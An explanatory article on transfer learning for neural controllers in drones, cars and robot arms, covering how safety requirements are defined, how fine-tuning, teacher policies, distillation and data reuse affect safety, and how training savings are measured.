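# Transfer learning for neural controllers in autonomous systems: how much training it saves and whether safety carries over

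## Neural controllers, related tasks and what it means for a controller to be safe

Transfer learning for neural controllers means reusing a control network trained on one task for a related task, so that the new task needs less training or none. For example, the network may fly a drone that now carries a heavier payload, or change lanes in denser traffic than before. Reuse can save a lot of computation and trial and error. But a controller that performs well on the new task may still be unsafe there, depending on how safety is defined.

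### Neural controllers and how they learn

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the policy turns each racing drone's own observations into a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, which a simpler onboard controller tracks. *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on camera-based drone racing, describes such networks as the state of the art in the sport. In 2022, one of them, Swift, became the first to beat champion-level human pilots head to head.

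The controller acts on a system whose next state depends on the present state $x_k$, the action $u_k$ and a random disturbance $w_k$. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write this rule, the system's dynamics, as $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$. Designers often know the dynamics only in part. For example, Brunke and colleagues mention that the mass distribution of a carried payload may be unknown.

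Most of the controllers discussed here learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The problem is usually formalised as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a distribution of starting states, a reward for each step and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better consequences become more likely. Imitation learning instead trains the network to copy recorded expert behaviour. The two methods combine well. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies in simulation by self-play, where copies of the policy share the road, and added 30 minutes of human demonstrations.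 Self-play alone can produce driving that is effective but follows conventions no human driver shares.

### Source task, target task and the cost of starting from scratch

The source task is the one the controller first trained on, and the target task is the new one. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) equates a task with its Markov decision process, so source and target may differ in any component of that process. Its running example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The two tasks may differ in the positions the runner can occupy, the torques its joints can apply, the reward (distance alone, or distance minus a penalty for hard acceleration), the physical rules or the starting states.

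The dynamics deserve the most attention for safety, because they can change while everything the engineer wrote down stays the same. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (2023) isolates this case by using source and target tasks that share states, actions and reward and differ only in how the state evolves. Other pairs of tasks differ in the machine itself. In *Sustainable Transfer Learning for Adaptive Robot Skills*, Abuibaid, Gafur and colleagues (2026) moved a policy for putting a peg into a hole from one robot to another. They compared zero-shot transfer (running the old controller with no further training), fine-tuning (continuing its training on the new robot) and training from scratch. The unchanged controller succeeded less often and took longer, while fine-tuning improved performance markedly and needed fewer training steps.

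Training from scratch takes a long time because the controller usually begins by acting at random. Learning from that start can be very slow when rewards are rare (*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, 2020). In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a simulated HalfCheetah through eight stages of one million steps each, removing and restoring a leg between stages. One run took 4 to 6 hours on a 24-core workstation. Runs with a four-legged robot or a robot arm took 12 to 14 hours. These times are modest, but simulators run faster than real time. A physical robot that makes 20 decisions a second would need about 111 hours of operation for the same eight million steps.

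Training a controller from scratch on real vehicles would also cause accidents. The simulated cars in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) at first behave randomly and crash frequently, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. Reusing an old controller could therefore prevent accidents as well as save training time, but only if it starts out safer than a random one, which it may not do on a sufficiently different task.

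### A limit, a probability or a rule

The standard way to put safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a safety cost $c$, a number charged for each unsafe event or for too small a safety margin, and a limit $d$ on how much of it the controller may accumulate on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

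Here $\pi$ is the controller, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the length of an episode. The problem is to find the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this formulation to its convenience: cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and proceed much as before.

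A limit on expected damage can still allow much higher damage in individual episodes, as *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a small decision problem. At each step the controller either goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right and collects nothing more. If expected damage may not exceed $c$, the best controller goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 5$, average damage is exactly 5, but a short calculation shows that about one episode in six brings no damage and about one in six brings ten units or more. If damage must never exceed 5 in any episode, the best controller goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5.

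A stricter requirement bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set, the set $\mathcal{C}$ of states the system is allowed to be in, up to a horizon $T$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C}\ \text{for all}\ t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of at least one violation. They point out that this chance constraint is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although a suitable cost can imply it. The implication rests on an inequality that Wachi and colleagues prove: the probability of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode thus guarantees at least a 99% chance of a clean episode. The converse fails. A controller that strays in one episode out of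 a hundred, and then stays outside the safe set for a hundred steps, meets the 99% requirement while averaging one unsafe step per episode.

Published chance constraints also differ in what the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee over a long run than the same probability for the whole run. If a system is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance of staying safe through all of them.

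The strictest requirement is a hard rule, which the system must never break, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles at every step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says hard rules suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, like a collision, while softer limits are adequate for exploration in simulation or for small, recoverable excesses. Hard rules make the system behave cautiously and require an accurate model of it. The second is the bigger problem for transfer, because a new payload or road surface can make the old model inaccurate.

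### Safe when, and on which task

When a controller is reused for a second task, a safety requirement can apply to the first task, the second task or the period of learning between them, and the strength of the requirement does not determine which.

| Term | Controller in question | Task | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time safety | Every intermediate version that acts while learning goes on | Target | Few or no violations along the way |
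| Target-task safety | The finished controller | Target | It meets the new task's requirement |
| Source-task safety | The updated controller | Source | It still meets the old task's requirement |

With zero-shot transfer, only one of the three rows, target-task safety, remains an open question. No learning takes place, and because the weights don't change, the controller behaves on the old task as it did before. Fine-tuning leaves all three rows open, and a good result on one is poor evidence for the others.

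Training-time safety and target-task safety are already distinct in ordinary safe reinforcement learning, where there is only one task. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues sorted several dozen algorithms by whether theory guarantees safety during training, after training has converged, or both. Some methods for the constrained Markov decision process guarantee it only after convergence. COptiDICE learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so it cannot cause an accident during training, but the survey lists no guarantee for the resulting controller. Constrained policy optimisation, one of the best-known methods in the field, has neither guarantee in their table. Mestres and colleagues similarly object that the common constrained methods generally do not keep the constraint satisfied throughout learning.

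Source-task safety is absent from that literature because it can only be studied when there is a second task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, measured it in Frozen Lake, a small grid world where an agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole. Their source and target tasks had holes in different places. After plain fine-tuning, the controller reached the goal in every episode of the target task, so it was also safe there, since a fall ends the episode. On the source task, however, the share of safe trajectories had dropped from 1.00 to 0.10, averaged over ten training runs. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. Their own method kept the source-task figure at 1.00. Its proof covers only the source task, so it does not limit how often the agent falls while learning the target task or guarantee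 that the finished controller avoids the new holes.

A low safety cost can also be misleading, because a controller may keep it low by failing at its task. In Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, the arm had to push buttons or close drawers without tipping a coffee mug. A safety-oriented algorithm called CPPO-PID accumulated an average training cost of about 18,000, against 112,000 for a standard algorithm with no safety term, but it completed only about 1% of its tasks, against 89%. The costs varied enormously between runs, so the ratio is rough, but given the completion rates, the arm almost certainly avoided tipping the mug largely because it failed to do the tasks. Coursey and colleagues' formal definition of the problem guards against this by requiring the highest reward on the current task, while keeping expected cost under the limit on the current task and every earlier one, and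 reward on the earlier tasks close to its former level.

### The same controller on a wet road

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its controller starts full braking when the gap shrinks to 30 m. On a dry road the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², and the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25\ \text{m}$$

so the car stops 5 m short. Every approach at this speed ends the same way, and the controller satisfies even a hard rule against collisions.

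On a wet road, the same brakes decelerate the car at 4 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance to 50 m. The network's weights are unchanged, so the controller still gives the same braking command 30 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2\times 4\times 30} \approx 12.6$ m/s, about 45 km/h. When braking begins, the car has not yet violated any constraint, since it is still 30 m away, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, states more generally that satisfying a constraint now does not guarantee safety later. The dynamics determine which of the states that satisfy the constraint now will inevitably lead to a violation.

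Other changes also make the controller fail. On the dry road, the car travels 6 m during a 0.3 s delay between command and braking, and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the requirement changes from "do not collide" to "stop at least 10 m away", the original controller fails it on the original road with no delay. The strictness of the requirement also matters. If one approach in 200 happens on a wet road, the controller collides in 0.5% of approaches, which satisfies a 99% chance constraint but violates a hard rule against collisions. A rainy month would raise the collision rate above 1%, and the controller would then violate the chance constraint too.

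Whether a controller is safe depends on the system it controls and the safety requirement, so a claim that a network is safe is incomplete unless it specifies both. Formal proofs of safety, such as barrier certificates, also apply to a particular controller on a particular system. A barrier certificate is a function whose properties show that a system starting in safe states never reaches unsafe ones.

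If fine-tuning the braking controller on the wet road moves its braking point from 30 m to 55 m, the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle in the wet and 30 m short in the dry, so target-task and source-task safety both hold. Training-time safety fails if the controller learns on a real road, because every attempt that brakes less than 50 m from the obstacle ends in a collision. If the transfer instead goes from wet to dry, with a reward for braking late, the controller can start at 55 m and move its braking point step by step to 27 m without hitting anything. It is then safe on the dry road, but on a wet road it hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s.

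## Judging whether an old controller suits the new task and choosing what to reuse

A controller's safety depends on both the system and the requirement, so an engineer who wants to reuse one should first list what has changed in either. The engineer should then run the old controller, unaltered, in a simulation of the target task and compare its reward and safety cost with those of an untrained network. This comparison shows whether the old controller is worth reusing and helps the engineer choose among its weights, behaviour and training data.

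### Checks before transfer

A new objective leaves the physics unchanged, so what the old network learned about how the vehicle moves still applies, and the engineer can recompute the reward for every stored step without driving again. Successor features, a technique for re-scoring known behaviour under a new reward, also rely on the physics staying the same. New dynamics are a bigger problem because the stored data and the old estimates of future reward now describe a different machine. New sensors or actuators may stop the old network from running at all, since its input and output layers have fixed sizes. A new safety requirement doesn't change the controller's behaviour but may make it unacceptable. Several of these changes often occur together. For example, a payload slung under a drone changes both its dynamics and the clearance it needs above the ground.

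In the simulation, both controllers should face the same starting states, traffic and disturbances. Crash counts are a coarse measure, so it helps to use a safety cost that also registers close calls. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, transfer a lane-changing controller between simulated highways. They compute the cost from the distance $d$ to a nearby vehicle, the car's speed $v$ and a minimum time gap $T_{\text{safe}}$:

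$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{d}{T_{\text{safe}}\,v}\Big)$$

If the minimum gap is 2 s and the car drives at 25 m/s, the penalty is 0 at a distance of 50 m and 0.4 at 30 m, although neither is a crash.

The engineer needs to compare both the reward and the cost of the old controller with those of an untrained network. If the old controller has a higher reward and a lower cost, it is a good starting point. If both are higher, it may be more dangerous than the untrained network. A controller with low reward and low cost may simply be standing still. On the wet road, for example, the old braking controller hits the obstacle at 45 km/h, while an untrained network may hardly move the car. The old weights could still shorten training in a simulator, but the old controller should not supervise learning on a real road.

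If the old training data still exist, the engineer can compare the old controller's average return (its total reward per episode) with the average return recorded in the data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) recommends preserving whichever of the two has the higher return. Li and colleagues tested this rule in 63 settings, which combined 21 pairs of simulated tasks and datasets with three pretraining methods. Methods that preserve the controller did better in 24 of the 32 settings where the controller's return was clearly higher, and methods that keep the data in training did better in 19 of the 23 where the data's return was higher. The rule predicted a tie in the other eight settings and was right in only two, so it is useful mainly when the gap is large. It also considers only reward, and it was tested only with the task unchanged.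 On a changed task, the engineer would first have to recompute the recorded returns, which is possible for a new objective but not for new dynamics.

A controller that scores well in simulation may still do poorly on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. All the simulation-trained controllers solved their simulated tasks but did worse on the hardware. The car, for instance, often overshot its parking spot. Two controllers for the four-legged robot, one trained in 128 randomly varied copies of the simulator and the other in 8,192, performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained in 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward. When checking an old controller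 in simulation, an engineer should therefore vary uncertain quantities such as mass, friction and delay, and look at the worst results as well as the average.

### Starting from the old weights

The simplest form of reuse is to fine-tune a copy of the old network. This fits when the sensors and actions are the same and the old controller clearly beats an untrained one. The copy starts with all of the old safety behaviour, but plain fine-tuning does not prevent later updates from changing it.

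Performance often falls sharply soon after training resumes. The cause usually involves a second network. Many data-efficient algorithms train the controller, or actor, alongside a critic, which estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, training moves the critic's estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

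where $a'$ is the controller's next action. The actor in turn shifts towards actions with high estimates. If the old critic is wrong about the new data, these updates push the controller away from good behaviour.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the drop in controllers pretrained on a fixed set of recordings to underestimated values. Such pretraining is often pessimistic, meaning that it deliberately assigns low values to actions absent from the recordings so that the controller avoids them. Once the controller acts for itself, it reaches some situations that the recordings didn't cover. Suppose a step earns no reward and leads to a situation with a true value of 0.8, which the critic puts at 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the action that led there is 0.099 instead of 0.792, so a good action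 loses value too. The error spreads backwards from step to step, which the paper calls a downward spiral.

Their test used a simulated kitchen task, and they removed the recordings at the start of fine-tuning. Two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. A third, CalQL, which was designed for fine-tuning, recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop "unlearning" if recovery is possible and "forgetting" if further training can hardly repair it. The task had not changed, so the drop can also occur in a transfer between very similar tasks.

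The critic's error can also go the other way. When As and colleagues gave a simulated race car slightly different dynamics, an ordinary algorithm without pessimistic pretraining came to overestimate the value of many actions. The controller then favours those actions and reaches states that the critic has seen even less often. Their analysis, which assumes that the critic is already near its correct values, bounds the damage to a single controller update:

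$$\|\theta-\theta_{\text{eq}}\| \;\le\; \eta\,\|C\|\,q^{M}\,\|e\|$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights after the update, and $\theta_{\text{eq}}$ is the weights it would have with a fully adapted critic. The learning rate is $\eta$, $C$ measures how strongly critic errors affect the controller, $e$ is the critic's present error, and $q<1$ bounds the share of that error left after one critic update. $M$ is the number of critic updates per controller update. If $q = 0.9$, one critic update leaves up to 90% of the error, and twenty leave at most about 12%. The experimental results are consistent with this. On all three real robots, training was unstable when the controller changed as often as the critic, but worked when the controller changed once every 20 critic updates, at a lower learning rate.

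### Reducing the early drop

Zhou and colleagues' own remedy is a warm-up in which the old controller, with its weights frozen, acts for 5,000 steps. Both networks then train on the resulting data with a standard algorithm. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg, the pretrained controller succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes, including 11 of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A rival method that started with an untrained network and the same recordings succeeded in none after 50 minutes. However, 20 successes in 20 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) lists dependence on the quality of the pretraining data as a key limitation of the method.

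Later work found the warm-up less reliable. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured the drop from the initial success rate to the lowest one in the first 100,000 steps, and found that no warm-up length prevented it consistently across their simulated tasks. Slowing the critic's changes did not prevent it either. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the controller itself close to the old one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and that fades to zero over $T_{\text{KL}}$ steps:

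$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big],\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\,0\Big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two controllers' action probabilities differ. Across six tasks, penalizing this difference temporarily gave the best average final success rate and a much smaller early drop. Without the penalty, performance collapsed early, and with a permanent penalty it often stopped improving too soon. The benefit was clearest when the old controller was already good. In Cho and colleagues' theoretical bound, the loss from staying close to the old controller includes the number of steps spent close to it multiplied by the gap between that controller and the best possible one.

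The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues concede that their method still unlearns at first and value it for its fast recovery, while Cho and colleagues measure the depth of the drop. The depth matters more for safety during training, since a real vehicle has to drive with the worse controller until performance recovers. But both papers report success rates, which do not distinguish a gripper that misses the peg from one that breaks it. In experiments by As and colleagues, a warm-up steadied the four-legged robot and the car but made little difference for the arm, and it was not enough on any of them without the slower controller updates.

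Recovery is not guaranteed either. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), fine-tuning with IQL left the controller with a lower average return in almost every case.

Some engineers may prefer to discard the old critic and keep only the controller. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained critic gave little or no benefit on six simulated manipulation tasks and slowed learning on several of them. They explain that a pretrained critic has learned to evaluate the old controller, while fine-tuning needs one that evaluates the improved controller. But in an earlier experiment in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a moderately good controller's performance decayed when it was paired with a fresh critic.

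The difference probably arises because Dong and colleagues' algorithm trains a separate correction and never uses the critic to change the old controller's weights. A fresh critic is therefore a reasonable choice if something protects the old controller from the critic's early errors. A long warm-up alone may not be enough. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), longer warm-ups made fine-tuning worse when the controller received no guidance from the critic during the warm-up.

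### Freezing layers and adding small modules

A camera drone's network must turn pixels into something like distances and speeds, and then turn those into thrust. If the camera stays the same and only the flying changes, the engineer can freeze the early layers and train the later ones. With a new camera, it makes more sense to train the early layers and freeze the later ones. Freezing leaves fewer weights to train, which usually reduces the amount of data needed. But frozen layers cannot learn to detect anything new. If the old task had no overhead cables, the early layers may discard the details needed to detect them.

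Alternatively, the engineer can freeze the whole network and add small trainable modules. The best-known version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a module of rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing the module restores the old controller exactly, so the vehicle can return to its old task with its original safety behaviour. While the module is active, that behaviour is not guaranteed, because a small change in weights can still produce a large change in action.

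Freezing an entire policy can work if the policy can propose several quite different actions for the same state. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tested a pretrained generative policy of this kind. With 25,000 fresh steps in the buffer and no old data, fine-tuning succeeded when the researchers stopped training the policy to imitate the recordings and left it frozen. With a simpler policy, whose proposals cluster around a single action, performance stayed at zero whether or not imitation continued. The researchers suspect that the frozen policy restricts the search to physically sensible actions. This helps a transfer only if those actions are still sensible under the new dynamics.

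### Letting the old controller act first

Uchendu and colleagues' Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, an influential method from 2022, uses the old controller as a teacher policy that brings the system part of the way to its goal:

1. In an episode of $H$ steps, the teacher acts for the first $h$ steps, with $h$ close to $H$ at the beginning of training.
2. The new controller acts for the remaining $H-h$ steps and trains on the collected data.
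3. When the two together reach a set performance threshold, $h$ decreases.
4. Training continues in this way until the new controller handles the whole episode.

The method suits tasks with rare rewards. The teacher can be a neural network or a hand-written program, as long as it runs on the target task's observations. The engineer has to keep two controllers available and evaluate them repeatedly to decide when to reduce $h$.

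The theory explains when a teacher helps. In the worst case, simple random exploration needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With a teacher, a simplified version of the method has an error of order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{T^{1/2}}$$

after $T$ samples, for a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best controller visits a state and how often the teacher does. The teacher may thus choose poor actions, as long as it visits the states that matter. If it always avoids a narrow passage that the best route needs, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no assurance. An old controller that is safe because it is timid can therefore be a bad teacher.

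In simulation, the gains were largest when old data were scarce. On a maze task with 100,000 recorded steps, the teacher raised a standard algorithm's score from 33 to 87. With a million steps, the algorithm scored a little over 90 with or without the teacher. On one door-opening task with the full dataset, the teacher lowered the score from 50 to 29. Uchendu and colleagues also found that a teacher trained to grasp any object helped a robot arm learn to grasp one particular object, though less than a teacher trained on that task did. They warn that a deliberately unhelpful teacher, such as one that stands still in a maze, can make learning slower than random exploration.

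The handover itself can disrupt training. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each change in $h$ also changes the states in which the new controller starts. Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current controller's data, perform poorly under that shift.

The order of the handover also affects safety. The new controller practises the end of the episode first, which in a landing is the most dangerous part, and the teacher's safe behaviour covers only the steps before the handover. Huang and colleagues' method instead returns control to the teacher whenever the safety cost becomes too high.

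### Distilling or correcting the old behaviour

Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the old controller's actions. The engineer runs the old controller, records the states and its action probabilities, and trains the new network to match them, for example by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)\big]$$

Distillation trains the new network to copy the old controller before ordinary training on the target task. It is the natural choice when the new network has a different size or different sensors. In a simulator, the old controller can act on its original inputs while the new network receives the same scene through the new camera. Distillation requires an extra round of training, and the copy is never perfect.

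The copy's errors may fall in the situations that matter most for safety. If emergency manoeuvres make up one recorded state in 10,000, the copy can get all of them wrong and still match the old controller in 99.99% of states. The engineer should therefore add near-accidents to the recordings and measure how much less safe the copy is than the old controller before training it further. Even a good copy may be unsuitable. Huang and colleagues note that a teacher's actions can be safe but inefficient, or wrong for the new traffic.

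A learned correction keeps the old controller in use and adds a limited adjustment to each action. In the algorithm that Dong and colleagues used, the old controller proposes an action $a$, and a small second network adds an edit $\hat a$ between $-b$ and $b$. The system samples several original and edited actions and executes the one with the highest estimated value. This method suits a controller that is already nearly right. The vehicle has to run both networks continuously, and the limit $b$ restricts how much the controller can improve.

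A drone with a new payload shows the trade-off. A 1 kg drone needs 9.8 N of thrust to hover, and adding a 0.2 kg payload raises this to 11.8 N. If the old controller still commands 9.8 N and the correction is limited to 1 N, the drone accelerates downwards at 0.8 m/s². A limit of 3 N lets the drone hover, but it also lets a badly trained correction reduce the thrust by almost a third of the original 9.8 N. Either limit keeps each action close to the old one, but neither guarantees that the drone stays in the safe set, because the effects of small differences in action can add up over many steps.

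### Reusing stored data

The engineer may also reuse the old recordings, with or without the old weights. A common method fills half of each training batch with old data and half with new. It suits cases where the data are better than the old controller, or where only the objective has changed. If the old recordings include crashes, the critic can learn from those crashes without anyone repeating them. Recordings from a careful controller contain few crashes, so the critic can learn little from them about where the dangers are.

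When the dynamics change, the old data become partly false. A dry-road recording shows the car stopping in 25 m, and a critic trained on it will overestimate the safety of late braking in the wet. To address this, As and colleagues start with an equal mix of old and new data and gradually reduce the old share to zero, so that the simulator's data stabilise the first updates without influencing the final controller. In a separate experiment on three real robots, they reused data from earlier runs on the same robot, which made learning faster and more reliable on all three. Old data can slow training even if they are accurate. Zhou and colleagues found that methods that continued pessimistic training on old recordings learned more slowly and produced worse controllers.

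### Robot models pretrained on many tasks

Some engineers start from a large model that has learned from many tasks, such as a vision-language-action model. This kind of model is trained first on images and text and then on robot demonstrations, so that it can turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. It suits jobs with varied objects and instructions, but it is expensive to train and run. Fine-tuning it on a narrow set of demonstrations can also destroy much of its general knowledge. Engineers usually address this by mixing general images and text into the training data, but this is expensive, and finding the right proportion takes many trial runs.

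Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, avoid this by writing robot movements as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres. The new data then resemble what the model already knows, so LoRA modules are enough. The resulting model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about images, and in more than 800 trials on a real robot it could handle some tasks and instructions that were not in its robot training. These results concern general knowledge. A model that can still name a glass vase may knock it over, so the engineer has to test safe movement separately.

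Training such a model further with reinforcement learning causes the same early drop in performance as in smaller controllers. *FORCE* (2026) describes a warm-up that adds a small batch of the model's own attempts to the old recordings and trains a cautious critic on the mixture before full fine-tuning.

### Negative transfer and the choice of method

An early drop means that a controller performs worse than it did at the start of training, whereas negative transfer means that reusing it works worse than training from scratch. A controller can therefore drop at first and still save training overall, as the peg-inserting arm did. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that on a simulated task in which a hand moves a ball, starting from the pretrained controller worked far worse than starting from random weights with the old data in the buffer. On a large maze, the pretrained controller worked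 much better.

Huang and colleagues attribute negative transfer to a mismatch between source and target that makes the old knowledge misleading. The mismatch can come from a critic that wrongly values new situations, a teacher that never visits the important states, or data recorded under dynamics that no longer apply. Relying on a weak controller for too long also slows learning. The most direct way to detect negative transfer is to run a short trial of training from scratch and compare the results after the same number of steps.

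The starting points below are based on these findings and on reasoning about how each method works. No experiment has compared all of them on the same transfer.

| What has changed | What to reuse first | What to watch for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Objective only | Old weights with a fading penalty for leaving the old controller; stored data with recomputed rewards | The new reward may favour riskier behaviour |
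| Dynamics, slightly | A limited correction, or old weights with a warm-up and slow controller updates | Old actions may no longer be safe; phase out old data |
| Dynamics, strongly | Old weights in simulation only, and only if they beat training from scratch | Do not use the old controller as a teacher on the real system |
| Sensors | Distillation into a new network, or new early layers with the later ones frozen | The copy may fail in rare emergencies |
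| Actuators | Frozen early layers with new output layers | The old choice of actions is lost, so treat the controller as untrained |
| Safety requirement | Old weights and stored data with recomputed safety costs | The old controller may violate the new rule from the first step |
| Same system, but a longer task with rare rewards | Old controller as a teacher that acts first | The new controller takes over near the goal, which may be the most dangerous part |
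| Wider range of objects and instructions | Pretrained robot model with small trainable modules | Retained general knowledge is no evidence of safe movement |

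## Measuring how much training is saved

To measure how much training transfer saves, an engineer compares two learning curves on the target task, one for a controller that starts from old knowledge and one for an untrained controller. The short run from scratch that exposes negative transfer also provides the second curve, which is the baseline. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) tested each controller before training and after every 1% of training, averaging 50 episodes each time. The test before training matters because a reused controller may already be ahead.

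### Four measures of a saving

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out measures that researchers still use. Let $J_{\text{T}}(n)$ be the average return after $n$ training steps on the target task with transfer, and $J_0(n)$ the average return after $n$ steps from scratch. Four quantities then compare the curves:

- Jumpstart, the difference at the start: $J_{\text{T}}(0)-J_0(0)$
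- Time to threshold, the steps needed to reach a chosen return $\tau$: $n(\tau)=\min\{n : J(n)\ge\tau\}$, calculated for each curve
- Difference in final performance after $N$ steps: $J_{\text{T}}(N)-J_0(N)$
- Transfer ratio, which compares the areas $A_{\text{T}}$ and $A_0$ under the two curves: $r=(A_{\text{T}}-A_0)/A_0$

Suppose two controllers produce these success rates:

| Training steps on the target task | 0 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |
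|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5% | 30% | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| With transfer | 40% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The transferred controller starts 35 percentage points ahead of the one trained from scratch (the jumpstart) and reaches 90% in a quarter of the steps, but it finishes only one point ahead. If we approximate the area under each learning curve by the average of its recorded values, the areas are 80.6 with transfer and 51 without, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.58.

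The speed-up depends on the success threshold. At 75% success, it is threefold. At 91%, it can't be calculated, because the controller trained from scratch doesn't reach that level within a million steps. At 30%, the transferred controller meets the threshold before any training on the target task. Researchers who pick the threshold after seeing the learning curves can therefore choose the speed-up they report. They should set the threshold beforehand, preferably at the success rate the target task requires.

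The definition also counts the first time a controller crosses the threshold, even if its performance then collapses. In *ADEPT* (2026), a pretrained controller for dexterous manipulation performed well zero-shot, but direct fine-tuning cut its success at reorienting objects to 0% within a few updates. Such a controller would count as reaching a modest threshold at step zero. Requiring controllers to stay above the threshold for several tests in a row avoids this.

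The transfer ratio has a different weakness. Taylor and Stone point out that it changes when a constant is added to the reward. Areas of 1,000 with transfer and 500 without it give a ratio of 1. A bonus that adds 500 to both areas lowers the ratio to 0.5, although neither controller behaves differently. If penalties make the areas negative, the ratio can have the wrong sign, as when an improvement from −500 to −250 gives −0.5. The name is also ambiguous, because Zhu and colleagues use "transfer ratio" for the final performance with transfer divided by the final performance without it. For the curves in the table, that ratio is 1.01.

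### When the source task pays for itself

A learning curve for the target task normally starts at step zero, even if the source controller took millions of steps to train. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* calls this weak transfer, and uses "strong transfer" for comparisons that include the source training. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods in their survey were evaluated without counting source training. This is reasonable if someone already needed the source controller for its original task, but if an engineer trains it in order to reuse it, those training steps belong in the comparison.

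Suppose training from scratch takes 1,000,000 steps, training with transfer takes 250,000, and the source controller cost 1,500,000. Each target task saves 750,000 steps, so the number of target tasks needed to recover the source cost is

$$k=\frac{1{,}500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000-250{,}000}=2$$

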